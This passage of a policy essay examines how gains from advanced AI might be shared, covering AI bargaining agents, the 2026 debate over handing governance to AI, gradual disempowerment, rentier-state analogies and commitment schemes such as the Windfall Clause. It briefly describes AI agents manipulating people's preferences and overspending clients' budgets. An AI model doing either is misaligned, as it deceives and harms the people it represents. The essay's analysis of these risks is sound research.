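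Forethought says it has not studied threats in much depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them. A law against threats might help, but Forethought is unsure whether every group would accept one or whether it would last. Groups that expect to gain from threats would have reason to oppose it. Still, bargaining may be better than fighting. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, points out that rivals can often expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

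### AI agents that bargain for everyone

People could instead settle each conflict separately, without agreeing on one overall goal. This approach comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people could resolve many disputes by private agreement. Suppose a factory earns $1,000 a week from a process whose smoke does $600 of harm to a neighbour. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory can buy permission to pollute for between $600 and $1,000. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour would pay at most $600 to stop it, which is less than the $1,000 the factory earns, so the factory runs in both cases.

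Economists later turned this reasoning into the Coase theorem. Under the theorem, two sides will reach an efficient outcome, whoever has the right at the start, if rights are clear, bargaining is free, both sides know what is at stake and they can enforce their agreements. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free. Thousands of people who breathe the same smoke can't easily find one another, agree on a price and hire a lawyer.

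Krier, who leads policy work at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could remove most of these costs. In his proposal, each person would have an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could charge diesel trucks a high price to use their street, and each truck's agent would pay or choose another route. If a woman in labour needed to reach hospital, her neighbours' agents could let her through for free. Ten thousand residents could also organise almost instantly to bargain with a polluter. Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in a research plan for the British agency ARIA.

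This would suit disputes about traffic and noise, where people can accept money for a small inconvenience. Krier doesn't think it would work against someone who wants to release a deadly virus, and he leaves such threats to the state. He would also use equal votes instead of money for some community decisions. The state would still have to enforce contracts, and he acknowledges that it could break its own promises.

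Even perfect bargaining would not settle who starts with which rights. In the factory example, a neighbour with a right to clean air might sell it for $800 and end up $200 better off after the harm. Without that right, the neighbour would lose $600. Who starts with the right can also affect whether the factory runs. Suppose a poor neighbour could pay only $600 for clean air but would not give it up for less than $1,500. The factory would stop if the neighbour had the right but keep running if the factory had it.

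Krier calls the starting allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with existing law and let democratic governments change it. That is sensible for parking and noise, where courts have centuries of experience, but much less law covers who may direct a superintelligence or own an asteroid. Starting with today's distribution of property would also favour people who are already rich.

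AI agents would also have reasons to bluff. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, and one of them demands a fortune. Krier suggests that each homeowner privately tell a computer the lowest price they would accept, and that everyone receive the same amount. He thinks nobody would gain by exaggerating, but if everyone must agree, the price has to satisfy the person with the highest minimum. That person can gain by exaggerating as long as the developer still pays. Krier's other idea, a tax on the value that people claim, would make exaggerating more expensive.

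Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Faster negotiation doesn't remove this obstacle. It might disappear if agents could prove what their owners wanted, but many owners would prefer to keep that secret.

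### When one side has a better agent

A commenter on Krier's essay at Cosmos Institute objected that a world of contracts could favour the rich, because they would have better agents. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of such markets, also predicts that results will depend on how capable the agents are. Krier replies that the technology will become cheap and that governments could give poorer people vouchers for it. Vouchers would guarantee everyone an agent, but the rich could still have better ones.

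Early experiments suggest that differences between bargainers matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people with language models and statistical programs in a game where players traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. The statistical programs gained the most by bargaining hard, although other players often rejected their offers. People and language models did about equally well, but the language models made more cautious and generous offers. The experiment compared bargaining styles under the same conditions, so it provides little evidence of how much a strong agent could take from a weak one.

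In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models buy and sell consumer products for imaginary clients. Some models got significantly better deals than others, and some spent more than their clients could afford. In Project Deal, an experiment that Anthropic ran in December 2025, Claude models traded belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend, and made 186 deals. When some employees had a stronger model than others, the stronger model got better prices, and the employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice.

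The stakes were small, and none of these agents was superintelligent. But the last result is a problem for Krier's argument that people will quickly abandon agents that serve them badly, because people can do so only if they can tell that they are being served badly. A person could ask a second agent to check the first, but would then need some reason to trust the second.

A superintelligent agent might also get its way by changing what people want. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, works out when a government could redistribute wealth and then rely on markets for a fair and efficient result. One condition is that AI systems don't manipulate people's preferences. If an agent persuades a family to stop caring about clean air and then buys the right to pollute it, both may be pleased, but their agreement no longer shows that the deal was good.

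### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that if curing cancer meant "you are going to lose all agency and control", it was "a terrible sales pitch". The Straits Times quotes both in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

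Neither man named a company, but on 25 November the news site Axios reported that their target was a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should leave some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". Supporters of autocracy have long claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but argues that people should keep self-determination even if it is true, and that his argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

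The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks. In February he told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around, though predicting this does not mean he recommended it. Amodei says critics confuse governing with doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating that AI should be "just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products".

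All three men therefore say that people should stay in charge. It is harder to say where a task ends and government begins. A car that drives its owner to a chosen address is doing a task. So is a system that assigns scarce hospital beds, but it has to give some patients' needs more weight than others'. If officials always accept its advice, it is governing in practice, even if a person signs each decision.

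Amodei's argument also counts against a system like CEV, although Yudkowsky designed CEV to keep humanity in charge of its own future. The system would act on a prediction of what people would agree to, not on their actual consent. Yudkowsky answers that direct voting would replace the prediction as people grew wiser, but until then the system would decide whose votes were wise enough to follow.

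Arrow's theorem also applies to democracies, but voters who regret a choice can make a different one at the next election. A superintelligent system would offer the same protection only if people could change its goals after it had become powerful, and if whoever controlled it let them.

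## Why would those who control the machines share the gains?

Rulers and owners have often shared wealth and power because they needed other people. Kings needed soldiers, factory owners needed workers, and every government needed most of its subjects to pay taxes and not rebel. If machines could meet all of these needs, the people who controlled the machines could still choose to share, but they would have much less reason to.

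### When rulers needed people

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed at least a third of the population, so labour became scarce. The English Parliament tried to hold wages down with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but landlords kept competing for workers. Over the next century real wages rose, and serfdom largely disappeared. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe, yet lords there eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. Historians disagree about why the two regions diverged, but a lord's need for labour clearly did little for people who could not refuse to work for him. English peasants had a better alternative, because they could run away to a town or another lord.

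America had a milder labour shortage after the covid-19 pandemic. The economist David Autor tells Mounk, in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, that it helped to raise wages for the lower-paid half of workers.

Mass armies also gave ordinary people leverage. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), compared top tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that did not. Campaigners argued that a state which conscripted poor men's sons should also conscript wealth. Scheve and Stasavage think this appeal to fairness persuaded people, so soldiers' bargaining power may explain only part of the increase.

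Even repression took a lot of people. Toward the end, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) points out that a state could replace these employees and informants with an AI agent assigned to each citizen. The agents would cost far less, and unlike the border guards who opened the Berlin Wall in 1989, they might never decide the regime was no longer worth defending.

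### Votes in place of revolution

In a 2000 article and in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and his fellow economist James Robinson explain many extensions of the vote as concessions to people who might otherwise have revolted. Their theory starts from the observation that the poor can organise a revolution only rarely, during a crisis such as a lost war or a failed harvest, and that the chance soon passes.

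Suppose a country's income is 100 a year, of which the rich receive 60 and the poor 40. In one year out of ten, the poor are able to revolt. A revolution would destroy nearly half the economy but leave the poor with 55 a year from then on. The rich could try to buy them off with money, but the poor know that the rich would have no reason to keep paying once the threat had passed. Even if the rich gave up their whole income in the years when the poor could revolt, the poor would get 100 in one year and 40 in the other nine. That averages 46 a year, less than the 55 they would get by revolting.

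The rich can prevent a revolution by giving the poor the vote, which lasts beyond the crisis. Promising money would not solve the commitment problem, because the rich could stop paying once the crisis had passed. If the poor use the vote to set taxes that raise their income to 58 every year, they no longer gain from a revolution, and the rich keep 42 instead of losing everything.

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this account. Earl Grey, the prime minister who passed it, said he wanted reform in order to prevent the need for revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the idea in a 2015 study of the Swing riots, in which farm workers smashed threshing machines and burned haystacks between the elections of 1830 and 1831. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Places with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform, even though most of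 the rioters couldn't vote.

Countries also become democratic for reasons other than elites' fear of the poor. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution in just over half of them. In the others, divisions within the elite or pressure from abroad mattered more.

In this theory, the rich can also repress the poor, and they do so when it is easy enough. Automation would make it easier. If machines could defeat any revolt, the poor would have no prospect of getting 55, and the rich could keep their 60 without giving anyone a vote. The theory also implies that existing democracies would be less secure, because a rich minority that wanted to take away the vote would have less to fear.

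### How many supporters a ruler has to please

Revolution is only one of the dangers a ruler faces. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, starts from the fact that no ruler governs alone. The "selectorate" is everyone with some formal part in choosing the leader, such as all adult citizens in a democracy. The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It might be half the voters, or a few hundred generals and officials.

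A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which go only to its members, or with public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everyone. The better way to win support depends on the size of the coalition.

A ruler with a budget of $1 billion in a country of ten million people could divide the money among the coalition or spend it on clinics worth $500 to each inhabitant.

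| People in the coalition | Cash for each supporter | Value of the clinics to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $500 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| 2 million | $500 | $500 |
| 5 million | $200 | $500 |

The clinics are worth $5 billion to the country as a whole, five times their cost. But a ruler who answers to fewer than two million people will win more support by giving them cash instead. Even a selfish ruler will build the clinics if he has to satisfy a coalition of five million.

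A ruler with a small coalition doesn't have to spend the whole budget to keep it loyal. Suppose the budget is $1 billion a year, and the ruler pays each of 1,000 supporters $150,000 a year, which they expect to last ten years. A rival could offer each of them the most the budget allows, $1 million for one year. But any of the five million people in the selectorate could replace them once the rival had taken power, so a supporter who switched could count on only the first payment. Staying is worth more, at $1.5 million, so the ruler can keep the other $850 million a year.

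The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. Morrow and his co-authors responded with new tests that tried to separate coalition size from other features of democracy, and still found that coalition size mattered. Coalition size is also hard to measure, because dictators don't disclose whose support they need to stay in power.

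Full automation could greatly shrink the coalition. Rulers need generals to command soldiers, and senior officials to direct clerks and tax inspectors. A ruler whose machines fought, policed and collected taxes might need only the few people able to change the machines' instructions. If the machines obeyed the ruler alone, the coalition would be empty, and under the theory the ruler would have no reason to provide either cash or clinics. Alignment would make this worse, because it would remove one of the threats a ruler has to fear, a disobedient army.

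### When machines replace everyone

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to AI, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), does not assume a dictator. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need people in order to run. People control them visibly through votes and boycotts, and less visibly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and recruits. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

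In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors then have to do the same. If this happens everywhere, wages fall and people have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what people want. More of the economy might then consist of AI companies selling to one another.

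The change in the economy would also affect politics. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for rules that let them replace more, and to shape public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The state would collect more of its revenue from AI and less from its citizens, so it would lose less by neglecting their education or ignoring their protests.

Culture might once have slowed this down, because people who disliked the change could persuade one another to resist it. But AI systems would increasingly write the news, recommend what to read, and act as friends and advisers, so ideas would spread according to how well machines passed them on. Harmful ideologies used to weaken the communities that adopted them, which limited their spread, but machines could keep spreading them after they had ruined their human followers. People with less influence over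 culture would find it harder to defend their interests in politics, so the companies would face fewer limits on what they did in the economy.

The state could tax AI and use the revenue to support everyone, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state remaining responsive to them. Citizens have some power over a government that needs their taxes. They would lose that power if the government relied on AI taxes instead, and the government would gain power over them because they would need its payments.

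People might grow richer but have less and less say in decisions, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse outcome they describe, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Both could happen even if each AI system did what its immediate user wanted, because the problem comes from what the users are competing to achieve. Owners and politicians might therefore lose control as well.

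The argument relies on a series of plausible incentives, and nobody has measured how strong most of them are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did a tenth of the essential work, they would keep much of their leverage.

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine put more weight on deliberate choices by the powerful. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with valuable oil or minerals to end up badly governed. A government that gets most of its income from oil can neglect schools and courts without losing much revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get most of their income from AI to neglect people for the same reason. They expect firms to stop hiring junior staff first and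 then replace more senior ones, until those at the top have little use for anyone below them. AI could also do the jobs of the people who guard it, whereas oil wells still need guards.

### Does oil make governments worse?

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives on income from something like oil instead of taxes from its citizens. The standard evidence that relying on such income harms democracy is Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic, even after Ross controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

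Ross tested three explanations and found some support for each. Oil governments taxed people lightly and spent freely, which reduced the demand for representation. They could also afford larger security forces. And oil made countries richer without moving many people into the industrial and professional jobs where they learn to organise. All three would apply to AI, the last more strongly because AI could eliminate those jobs where they already exist.

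Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged the claim that resource wealth makes countries less democratic in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew, compared with how it would probably have developed otherwise. Comparing one country with another can't isolate the effect of oil, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in so many other ways, and Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency towards dictatorship, and in some tests higher resource income was associated with more democracy.

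Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy had changed during the long period Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data, they found that oil did hinder democracy from then on. If they are right, the political effect of AI will depend on who collects the profits as well as how large they are.

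Norway is the usual counterexample. It had given all adult men and women the vote by 1913, more than half a century before the Ekofisk oil field was discovered in 1969. Its governments taxed oil companies heavily, saved most of the proceeds in a public fund, and remained democratic. This suggests that good institutions can survive a large unearned income if they exist before it arrives. But most Norwegians went on working in other industries and paying taxes, so their government still needed them. Norway is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a country where nobody's work is worth paying for.

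The Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison in one respect, because they share a great deal with citizens whose taxes they hardly need. In February and March 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending, including 500,000 homes and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Saudis could not demand this in national elections, but the king had seen what was happening to other rulers. Migrant workers do much of the Gulf's work and receive far less, since an employer can send any of them home and hire another.

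Oil states therefore support part of the analogy. Their rulers can share generously without needing anyone's taxes, but they share partly out of fear and still rely on human police and soldiers if generosity fails.

### What political economists expect

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) worries about the middle class. He starts from a division between workers that became obvious during the pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because their jobs consisted of receiving information, thinking about it and sending out more. "Caretakers" had to go out and look after something in a particular place. Networkers were the lucky ones in 2020, but AI can learn to do anything a person can do through a laptop.

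Motors replaced muscles, while the telegraph and telephone gave people more information to think about. As a result, companies and governments created millions of office jobs in the twentieth century, and Myerson suggests that the growth of this educated middle class helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse the process by making large organisations cheaper to run and reducing the number of people needed to direct them. Myerson's account is a hypothesis, and there are exceptions. India, for example, has held democratic elections since the early 1950s, when fewer than one in five Indians could read.

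Myerson proposes strengthening the local foundations of democracy. Myerson (2021), in *Outlook for democracy and democratic institutions*, had already argued that independently elected local governments are the essential part of civil society. A mayor who runs a town well can become a credible candidate for higher office, so national leaders face competition from people who did not rise through their patronage. This competition would matter more in a country where a few people directed everything from the capital. But mayors need local revenue to stay independent, and a town whose residents have no taxable income would depend on grants from the national government it is supposed to check.

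Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks the first political effects will come from anger. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), he considers what would happen if the AI companies' forecasts came true. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In what Hall calls "jobless prosperity", people would lose their jobs while the economy boomed and investors got rich, whereas in an ordinary recession nearly everyone suffers. Voters might be angry enough to stop the boom.

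OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed new social contracts that include shorter working weeks and public wealth funds. Hall thinks these proposals cannot succeed because the public has not decided what it wants, no organised group exists to enforce the offers, and nobody knows yet how many jobs AI will destroy. He also argues from history that the people affected by a change usually force the powerful to agree to a social contract. This agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which elites gave away nothing until they had to. Hall would prefer the companies to publish data on how people use AI and whose jobs it is replacing, so that the people affected can negotiate with good information.

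Hall sees anxiety among American voters but no organised backlash so far. He tells Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that AI has not yet meaningfully affected jobs, and that voters reliably react when unemployment rises. He guesses that a backlash will start once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI. People may have been slow to organise because they expect AI to affect other workers more than themselves. In a 2023 Pew survey, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers in general over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves.

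People need leverage to extract a social contract. Hall's angry voters would still have their votes, but many would already have lost the power to strike.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho deliberately explores a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but terrible. His scenario begins with governments that badly need economic growth and fear falling behind China. They exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation, finance them and protect their secrets, until the industry and the security services are hard to tell apart.

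The companies then absorb the profits of other industries. Suppose an accounting firm saves $10 million a year by replacing its staff with AI. Once it has dismissed them and reorganised its work, its AI supplier can raise the price by $9 million, and the firm will pay because rebuilding the old workforce would cost more. Economists call this the hold-up problem. As workers lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more people need support, so the government has to make a deal with the companies that still have money, and they gain a say in what the state pays for. They could also cut off AI services to a country or a person they disliked, much as workers could once withhold their labour by going on strike.

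Carvalho argues that workers, investors and skilled professionals have always depended on one another, and that advanced AI and robots would end that dependence. Elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income, and some reason to undo public education and other reforms. People might also stop learning skills that machines do better, which would make them even easier to replace. He thinks output could even shrink.

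If powerful AI turns out to be cheap to build and run, the companies will have much less market power. Carvalho thought this had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download. Cheap AI would not restore the demand for human workers, though, so the rest of his argument would still hold. He gives no probability for the scenario as a whole. It requires many things to go wrong in succession, and elites who neither care about other people nor fear them. Carvalho says that governments built welfare states to stave off revolution, so much depends on whether machines would make elites safe from one.

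Some people who feel secure today might share the losses. Kaushik Basu warns in Mint that if a few thousand people control AGI, today's millionaires could find themselves in the underclass. This might widen the opposition to include millionaires, who still have a good deal of influence.

### If generosity costs almost nothing

Optimists can answer that people do not need leverage over someone who can make them rich at almost no cost. Suppose an owner cares a thousandth as much about everyone else's prosperity as about their own, and each doubling of income is worth the same to either side. The owner would then give away about 0.1% of their wealth. If the economy were a thousand times its present size and the owner had all of it, the gift would equal everything the world produces now, or about $14,000 a year for each person alive.

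Having several owners would also help. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of that economy, one of them could provide the same sum by giving away a tenth of their wealth, even if the other ninety-nine gave nothing.

Foreign aid is a rough test of how much people give to those who have no power over them. In 2024 rich countries' governments spent about a third of 1% of national income on aid, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7%. Extreme poverty persists even though these governments could afford to do far more to reduce it, so those who could help others at little cost will not necessarily do so.

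Those who control the machines might share the gains out of generosity, but only if at least some of them care a little about strangers and keep caring as their wealth and circumstances change. They must also not want every star for their own projects, or need everything they have to keep up with a rival. Even then, the recipients would get income but not power. They could be rich by today's standards and still have no way to object if the gifts stopped.

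### If people keep their votes

People in democracies can vote for a share of the gains rather than rely on kindness. Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working. They can't strike, but governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care and are afraid to cut them, because pensioners vote. Pensioners do have allies among workers, most of whom hope to retire and many of whom have retired parents. But in a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would be in a pensioner's position, and together they would form a very large voting bloc.

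Rich democracies have also been durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed. If wealth itself protects democracy, the wealth AI creates should make it safer. But every country in their data needed its people's work, so the study can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of the state's dependence on its citizens.

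AI could make voters more effective. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which researching political questions with AI made people better at telling true claims from false ones, though conventional internet searches helped about as much. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie in 2016 that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Many voters with AI assistants working around the clock could watch a government more closely than journalists can today.

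Governments can also watch voters. A 2023 study of China by Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest led officials to buy more facial-recognition technology and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Etzioni's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* cites this study as evidence that AI is already removing the old cost of surveillance. China has no competitive national elections, so the study shows how AI can help an established dictatorship, but is weaker evidence about whether a democracy would become one.

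Whether the gains are shared depends largely on the state of institutions when AI arrives. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that America in the 1950s and 1960s, with its steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy, would probably have contained the damage from AI. He thinks today's concentration of wealth and influence will magnify it, unless the shock provokes a reaction against the very rich. The elections of November 2026 offered some support for both possibilities. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the economic disruption and political corruption associated with AI helped drive voters to the polls demanding change.

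Votes will protect people only if the winners of elections control the machines. Human soldiers and officials can refuse to obey a president who has lost an election, and automated ones would have to be designed to do the same. Voters' governments must also be able to tax the wealth that voters want shared. Kenyans, for example, can't elect the Congress that could tax American AI companies. Carvalho expects AI companies to shift their profits to tax havens, as other multinationals do, so most of the world's voters could have very little to share out even if their democracies work.

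### If people keep their work

The least disruptive possibility is that people remain useful. Leicht and Ball, in *Betting on Humans*, contrast two stories about AI and labour. Most people now spend their working day directing machines of some kind, in jobs their ancestors could not have imagined, and in the hopeful story they will learn to direct AI too. In the other story, AI also does the directing and inventing, so people have no higher-level work to move into. Leicht and Ball do not claim to know which story is right, and they think policy could influence the outcome.

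A job that pays well does not necessarily bring political power. Audiences might always prefer human singers, and the best ones might earn fortunes, but a government could survive a singers' strike for years. Workers have leverage when they can stop something that the powerful need. If machines could do all but one of the tasks required to keep the electricity on, the people who did the remaining task could demand almost anything. But there might be only a few hundred of them, and a ruler could make them rich without doing anything for the rest of the population. Human work would protect people in general only if a large part of the population did work that the powerful could not do without, and were free to stop.

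Wages over the next few years may be a poor guide to whether workers will share the gains later. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the work of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, machines take over one task after another. Wages rise at first, because automation makes people more productive at the tasks they still do. They collapse only when few such tasks are left, shortly before automation is complete. If the economy follows this path, workers will have the most bargaining power while their pay is rising, when they will see the least reason to use it.

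## Can promises to share be made binding?

If workers used that bargaining power, their obvious demand would be a share of future income. But whoever agreed to pay it might later be able to stop without losing much, and the workers would know this when they made the deal.

Acemoglu examined this problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), an article about why societies keep policies that make them poorer. A political Coase theorem would predict that a country ends up with efficient policies, whoever rules it. Suppose a king blocks a railway because it would help his opponents organise. If the railway would make the country much richer, its supporters could offer him a share of the profits large enough to compensate him for the danger.

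Acemoglu argues that such bargains often fail because nobody can enforce them. A factory owner and a neighbour can take a broken contract to court, but the king controls the courts. If he promises investors low taxes on the railway, he can still seize it after they build it. If he gives up the throne for a pension, the new rulers can stop paying. In both cases one side has to trust people who will have power over it, so the king may keep blocking a railway that could have benefited everyone.

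*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the theory. Participants reached better outcomes when they could make more binding commitments, even if only some of them could commit. When they could commit to very little, they still cooperated more than the theory predicted, so people keep some promises that nobody enforces. But the stakes were small, and the experimenters enforced the binding commitments, whereas nobody can enforce a government's commitments.

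### Ten units a year

Suppose the owners of a country's machines promise the public 10 units of income a year. If they stop paying, the public holds a general strike, which costs the owners 30 units a year. Breaking the promise would save 10 and cost 30, so the owners keep it. Automation then makes most workers unnecessary and cuts the cost of a strike to 3. The owners now gain 7 units a year by not paying, and the most the public can enforce by striking is a payment of 3 units a year.

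While a strike would still cost the owners 30 units, the public could instead ask for machines that earn 10 units a year. This doesn't help if the owners can take the machines back later, because they would again gain 10 and lose 3. Ownership protects people only if seizing an asset costs more than stopping a payment. Seizure might cost more if courts still upheld property rights and other owners feared that they would be next. If that fear cost the owners another 8 units a year, seizure would cost them 11 and gain them only 10, so they would leave the machines alone.

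Control rights could have the same effect. Suppose the public could also switch off other machines that earn the owners 12 units a year. The owners would then lose 15 from a strike and a shutdown together, so they would have reason to keep their promise of 10. But the public could use the same threat to demand 15. The owners might fight harder to keep control than to avoid a generous payment, because they can't be sure the public won't ask for more later.

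### Promises by companies

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract in which an AI company promises, before it knows whether it will succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, for example those above 1% of the world's output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has made. Signing earns the company goodwill, and it costs little today because such a windfall is unlikely.

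The company would have to pay only once it had become extremely powerful. If it earned 3% of world output and had promised half of its earnings above 1%, it would owe more than $1 trillion every year. It could try to avoid paying by spending a small part of that on lawyers, or by moving its profits to a firm that had never signed. Because it would hold the money, a court order to pay would work only if a government were willing and able to confront the company.

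In *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, the Substack writer elsiejang1 lists the clause among several ways of sharing the gains, but prefers to let prices fall as productivity rises while the central bank keeps total spending on a steady path. This would not require any company to make a promise. However, people would still need an income to buy the cheaper goods, and the central bank could change its policy.

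OpenAI made a promise similar to the Windfall Clause and later withdrew it. The company began as a non-profit in 2015. In March 2019 it created a subsidiary to raise money from investors, but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose mission was to benefit humanity.

In December 2024 OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round the following spring, could reduce the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit received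 about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's board.

Critics had objected in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), that removing the caps would give investors profits that OpenAI had promised to the public. Altman's argument about competition is also weak, because if competition kept profits modest, investors would never reach the caps and would lose nothing by keeping them. The caps mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, which is the case its founders had designed them for.

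As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and were paid before the non-profit. They would receive the first $1 trillion the company ever paid out, and the non-profit would receive anything beyond that.

| Total paid out | Non-profit's share with the cap | Non-profit's share with 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
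| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

OpenAI's actual caps varied between investors, and the right to extra shares would narrow the gap in the last two rows. But the non-profit still gave up most of its claim on an enormous success in return for a better result in an ordinary one.

OpenAI had to negotiate the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there and could have gone to court to stop it. The conditions they agreed on included keeping the non-profit in control. The supposed beneficiaries, all of humanity, had no vote and no shares, and depended on two state officials for protection. Keeping the promise would have put billions of dollars of investment at risk.

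### How much control the public would have

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that produce income. Relying on charity gives people none. Trammell and Ho imagine a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which each owner of robots keeps cooperating with the others only if all of them give money to the public. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this, because the owners could renegotiate it among themselves.

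| Arrangement | Who holds the asset | Who could revoke it | What revoking would cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The company | The company, by evading the contract | Lawsuits and a bad reputation |
| Basic income | Existing owners, who pay tax | The legislature | Votes, if elections still matter |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The government, by spending or redirecting the money | Votes, and a fight over any constitutional protection |
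| Universal basic capital | Individual citizens | The state, by confiscation, or anyone able to buy people out cheaply | Votes, lawsuits and alarm among other owners |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Individual citizens | Whoever could disable the switches | Lost production as well |

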